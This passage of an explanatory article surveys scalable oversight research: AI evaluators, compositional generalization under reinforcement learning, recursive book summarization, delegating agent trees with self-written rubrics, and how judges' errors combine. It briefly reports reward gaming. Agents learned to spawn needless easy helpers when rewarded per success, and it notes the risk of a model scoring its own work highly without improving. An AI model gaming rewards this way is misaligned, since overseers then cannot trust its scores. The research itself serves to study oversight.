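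Naik and colleagues also did not train the agent or Claude. The agent received advice while it worked, but it did not learn over thousands of rounds what Claude would approve. The criteria also worked on harder tasks, but they might not work on an agent trained to satisfy them.

### Work without an answer key

All these experiments come from fields where people can check whether the work is good. The questions and competition problems have known answers, programs can be tested, experts can check proofs, and Kaggle scores predictions against hidden data. The researchers needed these checks to measure how often an evaluator was right. Nobody could measure that in the same way for evaluations of an economic policy whose effects take decades to appear.

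Mathematics may also be unusually well suited to moving from easy tasks to harder ones, because the standard is the same at every level. Each step must follow from the previous ones, whether the problem comes from a school contest or a doctoral exam. A judge trained on short stories, by contrast, has had little practice at checking whether a subplot is resolved 400 pages later. Even the proof verifiers had trouble with faults that depend on the whole argument. Kong and colleagues examined the flawed proofs that two of their models had accepted and found that nearly 90% had gaps in the reasoning or were incomplete.

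DeepSeek's method also depends on faults being matters of fact. If the verifier reports that the third line of a proof divides by zero, the meta-verifier can check that line. But if a helper reports that the middle of a novel drags, careful readers may disagree, and the meta-verifier has no particular line to check.

Researchers could still test condition 3 on work of this kind if people can judge it, even at great expense. They might train a judge on people's ratings of short stories, use it to train an agent to write novels, and then pay a panel of readers to assess the finished novels. They could compare these with novels by a second agent, trained only on short stories, to see whether the judge's scores on novels had helped.

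## Does skill on the parts become skill on the whole?

Condition 4 of the induction is that the parts can be put together. When people reuse skills as components, as Leike suggested for a research agent, a model that has learned several skills separately must be able to use them together.

Researchers have tested this on small problems with known answers, using atomic and composed tasks. An atomic task uses one skill once, such as adding an item to a list. A composed task takes several such steps that depend on each other, such as making ten changes to a list in order.

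### Practising one change at a time

*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) used five data structures, or ways of organising information in a computer. The simplest is an array, an ordered list of values. An atomic task might ask the model to insert a 4 at position 2 in the list [1, 2, 3]. Positions count from 0, so the answer is [1, 2, 4, 3]. A composed task might add two steps, deleting the item at position 0 and then inserting a 5 at position 1. The model reports only the final list, [2, 5, 4, 3], and an early mistake can make every later step wrong.

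The researchers trained one copy of a model on atomic tasks and another on composed tasks, using reinforcement learning for the same number of steps. A program gave a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. The training problems had lengths from 5 to 10, and the test problems had lengths up to 30. For composed tasks, the length is both the number of starting items and the number of changes.

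There were three levels of composition. At the first, the model repeats one skill, insertion. At the second, it has to switch between insertions and deletions that come in random order. At the third, the work branches and merges: the model splits a list in half again and again, works on the halves separately and combines the results. The training affected performance on composed tasks as follows:

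| Composed task | After atomic training | After composed training |
|---|---|---|
| One skill repeated | Slightly better | Clearly better |
| Two skills in a chain | Little or no better | Clearly better |
| Branches that merge | Little better, and soon near zero as length grows | Much better, but still falls sharply as length grows |

Composed training also transferred to atomic tasks, where it mostly worked about as well as atomic training. The main model was Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small model with 4 billion parameters. He et al. repeated the test of two chained skills with models from two other families, OLMo and Llama, and found the same asymmetry.

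The comparison is slightly unfair to atomic training. One composed problem contains at least five changes, so the copy trained on composed problems practised many more changes in the same number of steps. But this can't explain the result for merging branches. Even the untrained model got nearly all of the atomic merging tasks right, so more practice on them could not have helped much.

He and colleagues also ran a pilot study on tool calling, in which a model turns a user's request into commands, or calls, to other software. They trained one copy of a model on 300 requests that needed a single call and another on 300 that needed several. The copy trained on single calls did poorly on requests that needed several, while the other copy did well on both kinds.

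This is weaker evidence about composition, because the calls don't have to depend on each other. For example, a user might ask for the weather in several cities, and the model can look up each one without knowing the weather in the others. The copy trained on single calls had also never earned a reward for writing more than one, so it may have learned to stop after the first.

*OMEGA* (2025) reports a similar result in mathematics. Models were trained by reinforcement learning on pairs of separate skills, but never on a problem that needed both. They often solved more than 69% of the problems for each skill, but almost always did poorly when a solution had to combine the two. The exceptions were skills that were conceptually close and had improved enough in training.

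### How much atomic accuracy guarantees

A model that is good at each step might still fail at the whole task, because small errors accumulate over many steps and because the whole task may put the model in situations that were rare in its training on the individual steps. He et al. prove a bound that accounts for both problems.

Call a skill together with its input a situation, c, such as deleting 2 from a particular list. The bound uses three quantities:

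- e(c) is the chance that the model gets situation c wrong.
- q(c) is the share of atomic training tasks that consist of c.
- n(c) is the average number of times c comes up in a composed task of T steps, assuming that the model has made no mistakes so far.

The atomic error, ε, is the average chance of a mistake on an atomic task. With Σ meaning a sum over all situations:

ε = Σ q(c) × e(c)

A model that gets every step right also gets the final answer right. To fail, it must therefore make a first mistake at some step, so its chance of failing is at most the sum of its chances of a mistake at each step:

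chance of failure ≤ Σ n(c) × e(c)

Multiplying and dividing each term by q(c) changes nothing, but brings in the atomic error:

Σ n(c) × e(c) = Σ (n(c) ÷ q(c)) × q(c) × e(c) ≤ C × ε

The coverage factor C is the largest value of n(c) ÷ q(c) across all situations c. It is large when composed tasks often need something that atomic training rarely included.

C can't be smaller than T. Exactly one situation comes up at each step, so the n(c) add up to T. The q(c) are shares, so they add up to 1. This means n(c) must be at least T times q(c) for at least one situation, because otherwise the n(c) would add up to less than T.

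Suppose the atomic error is 1% and the composed task has 20 steps. If atomic training includes every situation in the same proportions as the composed task, C is 20 and the chance of failure is at most 20%. If errors at each step were independent, the chance would be about 18%.

Now suppose that only a fifth of atomic training covers situations that come up in the composed task. C is then 100, so the bound on the model's failure rate is 100%, and a 1% error on atomic tasks no longer guarantees anything. All of the model's mistakes might fall within that fifth, where its error would then be 5%, and 20 steps at 5% add up to 100%. The model might still do better than the bound. If those errors were independent, it would succeed about 36% of the time.

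The accumulation of steps alone can also guarantee failure. In an example from He and colleagues, an imaginary model has to insert the numbers from 1 to T into an empty list, one at a time. If T is 20 and the model always gets the first 19 insertions right and the last one wrong, it is right on 95% of atomic tasks chosen evenly from these insertions, but it never completes the composed task, which requires all 20.

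The bound is also optimistic because it assumes that the model does a step as well inside a long task as on its own, which may not be true of real models. Developers could reduce the error at each step, for example by having the model vote among several attempts, but voting helps only if the attempts do not all contain the same mistake.

Transfer from composed training to atomic tasks is easier to explain, because errors don't accumulate in that direction. If a mistake at the first step always ruins the final answer, a model that completes 90% of composed tasks must get the first step right at least 90% of the time. This guarantee covers only situations that come up as first steps, and it is weaker if the model can notice and correct a mistake later.

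### Why merging branches is different

For merging branches, He and colleagues had the model build a segment tree, which stores facts about a whole list, each half, each quarter and so on down to single numbers. One of these facts is the largest sum of any run of neighbouring numbers.

In the list [−2, 3, 4, −1], the best run in the left half is 3 alone, and the best run in the right half is 4 alone. But the best run in the whole list is 3 and 4 together, which crosses the middle and adds up to 7. To find it, the model needs the best run that touches the inner edge of each half. It has to work this out for the left half, keep the result while working on the right half, and then combine the two.

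The atomic tasks cover the four skills involved: splitting a stretch of the list, describing a single number, merging two descriptions and writing the result in the required format. A model could do all four perfectly and still fail to build the tree. After a split, it must choose which half to work on first, keep track of the unfinished half and return to it. Each atomic task contains only one job, so atomic training never includes this choice. This means q(c) is zero for such a situation, and the bound does not apply even if the atomic error is zero.

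Another reason merging is harder in a composed task is that the model has to find the right two descriptions in its own earlier work, whereas in an atomic task the question includes both.

He and colleagues scored only final answers, because requiring intermediate results in a fixed format made the model less accurate. Their results therefore do not show whether the model forgot the second half, merged the wrong descriptions or made some other mistake.

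### A little practice at combining

More favourable results come from experiments in which the model first learns the parts and then practises combining them. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) used 25 functions that change a string of characters, and gave them meaningless names so that the model could not guess what they did.

For example, func_15 puts brackets around every character, and func_16 removes a character if it repeats the one before. If func_16 is applied to "aab" first, it gives "ab", and func_15 then gives "«a»«b»". In the other order, func_15 gives "«a»«a»«b»", which func_16 does not change because no two neighbouring characters are the same. So the model has to know both functions and apply them in the right order, using the output of the first as the input to the second.

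Yuan and colleagues first gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the code of each function and collected its correct worked solutions. They then trained it on these solutions with the code removed, so that it had to remember what each function did. After that, they trained it with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for the right final string.

When this second stage used only single functions, the model reached about 90% on them but stayed below 25% on pairs and near zero on longer chains. Accumulated errors would not cause such a large drop, because a model that got each function right 90% of the time and could combine them freely would get about 81% of pairs right. Some of the drop may come from unusual inputs, since func_15 triples the length of a string. But the model also often ignored the composition or got its structure wrong.

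Training on pairs instead raised accuracy from 5% to about 30% on chains of three functions and from 1% to 15% on chains of four, although the model had practised only pairs. The test chains also used different functions from the ones it had practised combining, so it had learned something about combining functions in general.

This skill carried over to Countdown, a puzzle solved by using arithmetic to reach a target number. A model that had learned the single steps of Countdown and practised combining string functions solved 35% of puzzles at the third level of difficulty, though it had never practised combining Countdown steps.

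Training on pairs helped the model somewhat with longer chains, but its accuracy still fell quickly as the chains grew. A model that got each function right 90% of the time would score 73% on chains of three and 66% on chains of four, far above what this model achieved.

The training method also mattered. When Yuan and colleagues trained the model to imitate its own correct solutions for pairs, a method called rejection fine-tuning, its accuracy on chains of three improved by less than one percentage point. Similarly, in a study by He and colleagues, a model trained to imitate worked solutions written by a program did well on problems of the lengths it had trained on, but much worse on longer ones. Performance dropped less with reinforcement learning.

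*Select and Improve* (2026) seems to contradict Yuan and colleagues on whether reinforcement learning can teach composition to a model with no prior training in it. In its experiments, a model had to solve a chain of small algebra problems, carrying results from one to the next. Reinforcement learning on chains of three to five problems helped a lot if the model had already imitated solutions to chains of two, but did not help at all if it had learned only the separate problems.

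A possible explanation is that reinforcement learning can reward a correct attempt only after the model has made one. Yuan and colleagues started with pairs, which their model sometimes got right. The algebra experiment started with chains of three to five, which a model with no practice at combining skills may almost never have solved. If this is right, both results support starting with the shortest combinations and working up, much as Christiano and colleagues did in their toy problems.

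More examples of the parts can even make a model worse at the whole. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models that had to learn from examples in the prompt instead of from training. One task was to replace two words with their opposites, another was to swap two words, and the composed task was to do both, so that "Rich Humble" becomes "Proud Poor". Adding more examples of the separate tasks usually lowered accuracy on the composed task. The models often did only one of the two tasks, and were more likely to do the one with more examples.

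Adding composed examples helped. Presenting each separate example as a composed one with a step missing made clear where the skill belonged, and this also helped. The models could already produce many opposites and swap two words, but they failed to identify that this task required both.

### Whether the parts need their own training

Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, tested whether training on the parts is still useful when a model practices composed tasks. They used biographies of invented people. The two skills were recalling facts from biographies learned in training and using new facts given in the prompt. A composed question needed both. For example, the prompt might name a newspaper's new chief editor and ask for her business partner's occupation, which the model had to work out partly from memory.

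The main model was Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters. Cheng and colleagues tested it on three kinds of composed question. Some used a chain of relations that appeared in the composed training data, such as editor, business partner, occupation. Others put known relations into a new chain. The hardest included a relation that no training question had asked about. In the table, imitation means training on worked answers:

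| Training | Familiar chains | New chains | New relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts, by imitation | 35.2% | 28.2% | 24.1% |
| Parts, by imitation and then reinforcement learning | 28.4% | 28.3% | 27.9% |
| All composed questions, by imitation | 90.3% | 76.3% | 18.4% |
| Parts by imitation, then some composed questions by reinforcement learning | 73.1% | 60.9% | 50.9% |

The first two rows agree with the other experiments. Skill on the parts did not carry over well, and reinforcement learning on the parts made little difference. Adding 12,800 composed questions then roughly doubled accuracy on all three kinds of question.

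That is about 7% of the 181,000 composed questions behind the third row. Cheng and colleagues say that the results match on average, and both are about 62%, but the model that learned the parts first was much worse on familiar chains and much better on new relations. It had also trained on about 91,000 questions about the parts, so it needed 57% as many questions in total. Using fewer composed questions helps if they are hard to produce and questions about the parts are easy to produce, as would be the case when people can easily judge only the parts.

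Models that had learned only one of the parts, either recalling facts or reading them from the prompt, improved much less from the same 12,800 composed questions than the model that had learned both. So did models that had imitated a small number of composed answers, even though they started with about the same score as the model with both parts. A model's starting score on the composed task was therefore a poor guide to how much it could improve.

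The model also had to learn the parts well enough before reinforcement learning began. When Cheng and colleagues began it after only a little training on the parts, the model generalized poorly. Starting later worked much better, even though the model's scores on composed questions had risen only moderately in between. More training on the parts eventually stopped helping.

Separate training on the parts mattered most for new relations. In another comparison, the researchers trained models by imitation on composed questions, then by reinforcement learning on more of them. Over three runs, these models averaged 31.5% on new relations, against 48.8% for models that had learned the parts first. The two groups did not clearly differ on new chains of known relations. With a small Llama model, learning the parts first was also better for new relations, but worse for both other kinds of question.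 Composed questions can therefore also teach the parts, but what models learn this way seems more closely tied to the training questions.

These parts are not strictly atomic, because the questions that tested only memory, and those that tested only reading, already required the model to link two to five facts. The model had therefore practised following a chain before it saw a composed question, and only had to learn to mix the two sources. This may explain why so few composed questions were enough, and why it did fairly well on them before seeing any in training. By contrast, Yuan and colleagues' model, which had practised only single functions, scored near zero on chains of three.

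### One explanation for the three results

He et al. recommend training on composed tasks, while Cheng et al. recommend teaching the parts first. Both can be right if a model needs to learn the parts and also needs some practice combining them.

The models in the study by He and colleagues already had most of the parts. The question stated the rules for inserting and deleting, and the untrained models could often follow them. Further atomic training added little because the models lacked practice in combining the parts. The other two studies used invented facts and functions with meaningless names, so their models had to learn the parts first.

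Another test by He and colleagues supports the view that a model needs the component skills. They trained a model to build a binary search tree, which sorts values by a single number, and then asked it to build a similar tree that sorts points in two dimensions. The second tree requires a new skill, dividing the points along one dimension at a time. Training on the simpler tree helped only slightly, while training directly on the new task helped much more.

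The mistakes that remained after training also fit this explanation. Before practising composed questions, Cheng and colleagues' model typically went wrong about 20% of the way through a chain, and 86% of its errors involved facts in the prompt. Afterwards, it went wrong about 72% of the way through, and 70% of its errors involved facts it had to remember. In Yuan and colleagues' experiment, mistakes in combining functions became much less common, and 55% of the remaining failures were wrong outputs for a single function. In both cases, practice largely fixed how the model combined the parts, but the model was still limited by its knowledge of them.

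We can't tell from this explanation how much practice is enough. Fifty composed questions made a clear difference in Cheng and colleagues' study, but Yuan and colleagues' model, trained on pairs of string functions, scored 15% on chains of four. When tasks required merging branches, performance still fell sharply on longer problems, even after composed training. The amount of practice needed probably depends on how much the new combinations differ from those in training. These models were also small, and larger ones trained on more varied work may need less.

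### Who judges the practice

In all of these training experiments, a program could check the final answer to a composed task. Recursive reward modeling is for tasks whose answers nobody can check unaided. If an agent needs practice at combining its skills, somebody still has to judge how well it combines them, even if each skill was trained separately.

People could start with combinations of subtasks short enough for a person to read and judge. For example, an agent might learn to write a scene and then to connect two scenes. Yuan and colleagues' results suggest that this would help with somewhat longer work, but that it would help less as the work got longer. A plot that divides into several strands and brings them back together would be harder still, because an agent that had only connected neighbouring scenes wouldn't have practised anything like it.

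Developers would need helpers to judge the results of longer work. They might also train the agent on whole trees of delegated work, so that it practises dividing a task and using the results of the parts. Either way, reusing skills as components does not replace reusing trained agents as evaluators, because the evaluators may have to supply the reward for combining the skills.

A helper's own job can also be a composed task. To check a long proof, a verifier has to judge each step and notice any gaps between steps. Kong and colleagues' verifiers often missed such gaps. If the results for data structures carry over to judging, training a verifier on single steps would not teach it to find them. It would need practice on whole proofs, and its trainers would have to know which proofs had gaps.

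## Agents trained to divide a task and delegate the parts

Researchers can give a model practice at combining skills by training it on whole trees of delegated work, in which one agent gives parts of its task to others, which may delegate in turn. This requires a way to divide the task and a way to judge the parts. In 2021, researchers fixed the division in advance and people judged the parts. By 2026, models were learning to divide tasks themselves, and one system also learned to write the criteria for judging the parts.

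### Summaries of summaries

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained OpenAI's language model GPT-3 to summarise whole novels. Leike and Christiano managed the team, and the method draws on recursive reward modeling and iterated amplification. OpenAI's *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021) presents the project as a test of ways to supervise work that takes people too long to judge. The people paid to write and rate summaries took more than 12 hours on average to read a book and another hour to summarise it.

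GPT-3 could take in only 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words) at once. So a program cut each book into about 200 passages of roughly 600 tokens, and the model summarised each one. The program then joined neighbouring summaries in groups of 10 to 13, and the model summarised each group. Two more rounds usually produced a summary of the whole book. According to Dynamically Typed's *OpenAI Summarizing Books*, the shorter text of *Romeo and Juliet* went from 25,433 words to 72 summaries totalling 5,809 words, then to seven totalling 692, and finally to one of 116.

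Wu and colleagues first trained the model to imitate human-written summaries, then used reward modeling, with people comparing pairs of the model's own summaries. Training began with the opening passages of each book. Once those summaries looked reasonable, they added the task of combining them, and later tasks from the whole tree. A single model did the tasks at every level of the tree.

At the higher levels, people compared each summary with the lower-level summaries the model had worked from, without looking at the book. This was more than 50 times faster than reading and summarising a whole book. It also shows how, in Leike and colleagues' example of a novel, people can reward a plot summary without having read the book.

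The drawback is that the model builds each new summary from the lower ones and people check it against those same summaries, so nobody can notice a mistake in them. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, somebody asks for the main character's hand, and the rest of the chapter makes clear that it is for a dance. The model saw only the passage and summarized it as a marriage proposal. If the next summary repeats the mistake, a person who has read only the lower summaries will think it is accurate. Wu and colleagues liked the idea of letting people consult the book, with the summaries as an aid, but left it for later because it would have complicated the work and their models could not take in enough text.

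To judge the final summaries, two people read each of 40 popular books published in 2020, which were too recent for GPT-3 to have seen. Recent books were needed because GPT-3 did very well on a set of questions about older books and films without any summary. The readers wrote their own summaries, then rated the model's and each other's from 1 to 7. More than 5% of the best model's summaries got a 6, and more than 15% got a 5. People's summaries were much better on average, and the model's often read like lists of events. The model's whole-book summaries also got lower ratings than its work on any of the separate tasks.

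A model trained only on the opening passages and the first step of combining them did about as well on whole books as models trained on the full tree. This is encouraging evidence that training on easy levels can prepare a model for harder ones. But every level of this tree involves the same task, shortening a text, so the model had little new to learn as it moved up.

Wu and colleagues got disappointing results from training on the higher levels. The last large model they trained on the full tree was noticeably worse than the one before it. They had no good explanation and could not rule out a bug. They suggest that people's judgements may have become less reliable, since people agreed with each other less often when the lower summaries were less coherent. Recursive reward modeling would have the same problem, because bad reports from helpers lead to bad feedback for the next agent.

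The fixed division also limited what the summaries could include. In a mystery, an early detail may prove important only at the end. A growing resentment may show in dozens of small remarks, none of which belongs in a chapter summary. A program that cuts the text every 600 tokens cannot ask each helper to look out for such things, as someone who knew the whole book could.

### One model that launches copies of itself

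In *Recursive Agent Optimization*, Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) let the model choose how to divide a task. Their agent works by writing short Python programs. One command launches a copy of the same model on a task the agent describes. The copy starts with an empty memory, does the task and returns a result. An agent can launch several copies at once or wait for each to finish, and the copies can launch their own copies, up to a depth limit.

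Every agent in the resulting tree gets its own reward:

reward = success + λ × share of its direct helpers that succeed

Success is a number from 0 to 1, and λ sets the size of the bonus for good delegation. With λ at 0.4, an agent that completes its task while half of its helpers succeed gets a reward of 1.2. If it fails but all its helpers succeed, it gets 0.4. Gandhi and colleagues used this bonus on only one of their three benchmarks. They set λ to 0 on the other two because the untrained model already delegated enough to learn from.

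The model attempts each overall task eight times, and each attempt forms a tree of agents. Training compares an agent's reward with the average reward of the top agents in the other seven trees. An agent that does its part well in a failed attempt can therefore still get credit, especially if the other attempts failed too. Training also gives each level of the tree equal total weight, because the helpers can greatly outnumber the top agents.

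Both choices raised the success rate. After a short period of training on crafting tasks, the full method succeeded 89% of the time, compared with 79% when every helper received the top agent's reward, 75% without the equal weighting, and 61% without either choice.

How the bonus was calculated also mattered. In one experiment, Gandhi and colleagues rewarded agents for the number of helpers that succeeded instead of the share that succeeded. The agents learned to launch many helpers on easy, unnecessary tasks, and after about 40 updates their success at the real tasks fell sharply.

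The crafting tasks come from a synthetic game modelled on Minecraft. To make an item, an agent may first have to make its ingredients, and the ingredients of those. The depth of a task is the number of such layers. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model only on tasks of depth 4 to 6 and also tested it on shallower and deeper ones. They compared it with the same model trained by reinforcement learning to work alone:

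| Test | Working alone | Delegating |
|---|---|---|
| Crafting, depth 2–3 | 97% | 100% |
| Crafting, depth 4–6 | 87% | 98% |
| Crafting, depth 7–9 | 20% | 88% |
| Questions about long transcripts (average score) | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| Web research | 24% | 40% |

The result for depth 7 to 9 is the most striking. Atomic training did little for composed tasks in He and colleagues' experiments, but here the model was trained on whole tasks and their parts together. It also learned to adjust how many levels deep it delegated. Training allowed at most six levels, but the model used more on the deepest tasks when the test allowed it.

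The results on the other two benchmarks call for more caution. The transcripts record games of Dungeons & Dragons and run to well over 55,000 tokens. The model used here was larger, with 30 billion parameters, but during training it could take in only 32,000 tokens at a time. The agent working alone could not read a whole transcript, so it learned to search for keywords. It still relied on these searches at test time, when it could take in 256,000 tokens, enough to read everything. The delegating agent was instructed to read the text and avoid keyword searches, and the AI system that judged its helpers failed those that used them. Some of the gain may therefore come from teaching the model to read, which researchers could also do with an agent working alone.

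The web research test had only 50 questions, and the scores were 12 and 20 correct answers, so chance could explain some of the difference. On questions that both agents answered, delegating took 18 times as long, because each search usually depended on the one before. In crafting, where helpers could often work at the same time, delegating was 2.5 times faster on the deepest tasks. Gandhi and colleagues also tried an easier task, finding a single email that answers a question. The delegating agent learned faster at first, but the agent working alone caught up.

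Infini-AI-Lab's *TextCraft (Recursive Agent)* describes a separate version of the system, trained on the original Minecraft recipes. The whole team shared one reward, and accuracy rose from about 41% at the first test to about 80% after 500 updates. The lab did not train an agent to work alone, so the result shows that a model can learn this way, but not that delegating is better than working alone.

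In most of these tests, a helper's task is a smaller version of its parent's, as with the books. Gandhi and colleagues point out that many real tasks require different kinds of subtasks, such as searching, checking and debugging. Recursive reward modeling also requires different kinds of subtasks, because judging a novel is a different task from writing one.

### Rubrics written before the work starts

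In Gandhi and colleagues' system, an outside checker decides whether each helper has succeeded. For crafting tasks, the checker is a program that inspects what the helper made. In many other tasks, the model invents the subtasks itself, so no program can check them, and asking another AI system to judge every helper is expensive. A yes or no also cannot distinguish good work from work that barely passes. In *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents*, Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model to make these judgements itself.

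When an agent delegates a task, it also writes a rubric of weighted criteria. It has to do this before the helper starts, so it cannot fit the criteria to what the helper does. Afterwards, a separate run of the same model applies the rubric:

score = completed × Σ (weight × score on that criterion)

"Completed" is 1 or 0, and the weights add up to 1. For example, if a helper in a cooking game has to prepare a pepper, the rubric might give a weight of 0.3 to finding it, 0.5 to slicing it and 0.2 to leaving the knife free for others. If the helper does the first two perfectly and gets half marks for the knife, its score is 0.9. If it runs out of steps before finishing, it gets 0.

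An untrained model may write criteria that have little to do with success. Training it to write rubrics that increase the reward would not help, because the same model does the work, and it could learn to give itself high scores without improving. So Lyu and colleagues used outside checks for this part of the training. They saved the state of the game at the moment of delegation and ran the same subtask eight times. A program or another AI system then labelled each attempt a success or a failure. For every pair of a success and a failure, the model received a penalty:

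penalty = max(0, δ − score of the success + score of the failure)

A rubric gets no penalty if it scores the success higher than the failure by at least the margin δ. If δ is 0.2, a rubric that gives the success 0.6 and the failure 0.5 gets a penalty of 0.1, and one that gives them 0.5 and 0.9 gets a penalty of 0.6. Because both attempts are at the same subtask, the model cannot do well just by recognising which subtasks are easy.

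Another reward is for how the model divides the task. If the whole task succeeds, each delegation earns a reward equal to its share of the helpers that delegate no further. A delegation with six of ten such helpers working under it earns 0.6, while delegating something trivial earns very little. If the whole task fails, no delegation earns anything. Out of every 20 updates, 16 train the model to do the work, two to divide it and two to write rubrics.

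Lyu and colleagues tested the same small Qwen3 model on the crafting game, again training it only on medium tasks, and on a cooking game in which several agents share one kitchen and may need the same knife or stove. A program supplied the labels for rubric training in crafting, and an AI judge supplied them in cooking. The table gives average success over three runs. The top row is their version of Gandhi and colleagues' method, and the bottom row is the full new system:

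| Helpers' reward | Rubric writing trained | Division rewarded | Crafting | Cooking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside verdicts | No | No | 68.93% | 51.93% |
| Outside verdicts | Yes | No | 72.47% | 45.62% |
| Own rubrics | No | No | 72.26% | 51.10% |
| Own rubrics | Yes | No | 74.84% | 60.26% |
| Own rubrics | Yes | Yes | 74.31% | 65.07% |

Rewarding how agents divided the task made no clear difference in crafting, where the parts are nearly independent. In cooking, it added almost 5 points, and success on the hardest level rose from 5% to 23%. Rewarding the division did not help when the rewards came from outside verdicts.

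### Does learning to judge improve the doing?

Lyu and colleagues attribute their results to using one model both to write the rubrics and to do the work. They think learning to judge subtasks makes the model better at solving them.

The second row of the table is the most direct test of this. In that row, the model learned to write rubrics, but outside verdicts still determined its helpers' rewards, so the rubrics could improve its work only through what the model learned by writing them. Success rose by 3.5 points in crafting and fell by 6.3 in cooking. A ninth of the model's updates trained it to write rubrics instead of to do the work, but this is unlikely to explain the fall, because the same was true of the model in the fourth row, which improved. Lyu and colleagues conclude that rubric training helps only when the rubrics also determine the rewards. This fits the cooking result, but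 not the gain in crafting.

A simpler explanation is that better rubrics give better rewards. When the rubrics did supply the rewards, training the model to write them added 2.6 points in crafting and 9.2 in cooking. Scores could rise for this reason even if a separate model wrote the rubrics. Lyu and colleagues did not train one model to write rubrics and use them to reward another, which could test this.

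In one crafting experiment, Kimi, a much larger model, wrote and applied the rubrics without any special training. Success was 73.1%, compared with 74.8% when the small model used its own trained rubrics, and results varied by more than a percentage point between runs. So, at least in crafting, most of the improvement over the earlier method seems achievable without having the same model do the work and judge it.

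What the rubrics reward clearly affects success. A rubric that gives every attempt about the same score is useless, but when Lyu and colleagues added a reward for writing rubrics that spread the scores out, success in crafting fell from 74.8% to 65.8%, which is worse than with untrained rubrics. A rubric that gives a failure 0.9 and a success 0.1 earns as much of this reward as one that scores them the right way round. Using one general rubric for every subtask also did badly, at 67.8%.

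In cooking, the trained model could also try a subtask twice and keep the attempt that its own rubric scored higher. This raised success from 65.1% to 67.5%, about the same as when Kimi applied the rubrics. The gain is smaller than the variation between runs without selection, so it may be partly chance. The same procedure did not help a model without the training.

### Why the agents working alone scored zero

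In Lyu and colleagues' experiments, agents trained to work alone never solved a crafting or cooking task at either of the two hardest levels. This is weaker evidence for delegation than it seems, because each agent could take only 20 steps. Every helper gets another 20, so a tree of agents can do far more work in total. In crafting, each agent could also keep only about 10,000 tokens in context.

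Gandhi and colleagues' results suggest that either limit alone could have caused the zero. In their tests, when an agent working alone solved a crafting task of depth 7 to 9, it took 252 steps on average. It also processed about 8.6 million input tokens, or some 34,000 per step, mostly by rereading its own history. The two studies may define a step somewhat differently, but the difference is large.

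Their experiments also help to separate the two limits. An agent working alone with only 8,000 tokens of context solved none of the deepest tasks, even though it could take up to 20,000 steps at test time, so a lack of steps does not explain that failure. When trained with 40,000 tokens of context and tested with 256,000, it solved 20% of them. Given 25 attempts at each task, it solved 48% at least once. The delegating agent solved 88% in a single attempt, with either amount of context, and used about half as many steps as the 25 attempts.

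The limits therefore explain the zero but not the whole advantage of delegating. Delegation probably also helps by keeping each agent's job short. On the medium tasks used for training, an agent working alone needed about 60 steps when it succeeded, so the deepest tasks were four times as long as its usual practice. A delegating agent and its helpers together took 694 steps on those tasks, but each was limited to 25.

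Limits on delegation may also have held back the agents. Lyu and colleagues allowed three levels of delegation, while Gandhi and colleagues allowed up to 12 in their tests. Gandhi and colleagues' method solved 88% of the hard crafting tasks in their own tests, but 70% under Lyu and colleagues' limits. On a harder level that Lyu and colleagues added, their full system solved 6.13% of tasks, and the version without a reward for dividing tasks solved 11.52%. These low figures may reflect the limits on delegation as well as how little the agents had learned.

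### Who checks the whole task

Learning to write rubrics reduced the need for outside checks but did not remove it. In cooking, training used about 36,000 verdicts from the AI judge, down from 148,000 with the earlier method. When Lyu and colleagues dropped both these verdicts and the rubric training that needed them, the model did no better in cooking than with the earlier method. In every version, a program also checked whether the whole task had succeeded, which is possible because both games are synthetic and have clear goals. In DeepSeek's proof verifier, experts' labels played a role similar to that of the AI judge's verdicts.

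This system also judges work in the opposite direction from recursive reward modeling. A parent judges a helper's work, which is usually simpler than its own, and a program judges the parent's. The two 2026 systems are therefore better evidence about reusing agents as components than about reusing them as evaluators. The book summaries are closer to the proposal, since people judged the higher-level summaries with the help of the lower-level ones, but the extra training at the higher levels did not improve the results.

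Gandhi and colleagues suggest that future systems could combine different models in one tree, with strong models supervising small specialists or the other way round. Small specialists that check a stronger model's work would be much closer to what Leike and colleagues had in mind.

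## Do errors in the parts grow or cancel when they are combined?

Specialists that check a stronger model's work will sometimes be wrong, and somebody has to turn their separate reports into one score. Suppose that several helpers judge a novel. The final score can be wrong for four reasons:

- Nobody checks some aspect of the book, such as whether the chapters contradict each other.
- A helper gives a wrong verdict on an aspect it does check.
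- The verdicts are right, but the person combines them badly, for instance by letting good spelling make up for a plot that falls apart.
- The novelist learns during training to write books that the helpers wrongly praise.

Asking more helpers the same question can correct a wrong verdict. It can't reveal an aspect that nobody asks about.

### Twenty verdicts

Suppose a judgement depends on 20 partial verdicts, each 95% reliable, and all of them have to be right. If the errors are independent, the chance of that is:

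0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%

Now let three judges vote on each verdict. The majority is right if all three judges are right or exactly two are:

0.95³ + 3 × 0.95² × 0.05 = 99.275%

All 20 majorities are then right about 86% of the time, since 0.99275²⁰ ≈ 0.86.

This improvement depends on the judges making different mistakes. Suppose that 3 of each judge's 5 percentage points of error come from cases that every judge gets wrong. Voting can't help with those, so no verdict can be more than 97% reliable, however many judges vote:

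| Judges per verdict | Independent errors | 3 of the 5 points shared |
|---|---|---|
| One | 36% | 36% |
| Three | 86% | 53% |
| Five | 98% | 54% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 54% |

After the third judge, it is much more useful to find judges with different blind spots than to add more of the same kind.

The table also assumes that one wrong verdict ruins the result. This is reasonable for a proof, where one false step is enough, but some judgements are more like averages. If 20 helpers each score a novel and are typically off by 10 points, their average is off by only about 2 points when their errors are independent. If half of the variance (the average squared error) is shared, the average is off by about 7. One wrong score does less damage to an average, but 19 good scores can also outweigh the one that reflects a fatal flaw, so the person has to know which faults are fatal. The combination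 can then be wrong even when every score is right, as it can in Bowkis and colleagues' example of ten papers that rely on one theory.

### Errors over several levels

In recursive reward modeling, a judge's report may also depend on reports from the level below. Suppose each judge makes its own mistake 2% of the time and relies on reports about three different aspects, all of which have to be right. The second and third columns show what happens with one report on each aspect, and the last two show what happens when three independent judges vote on each:

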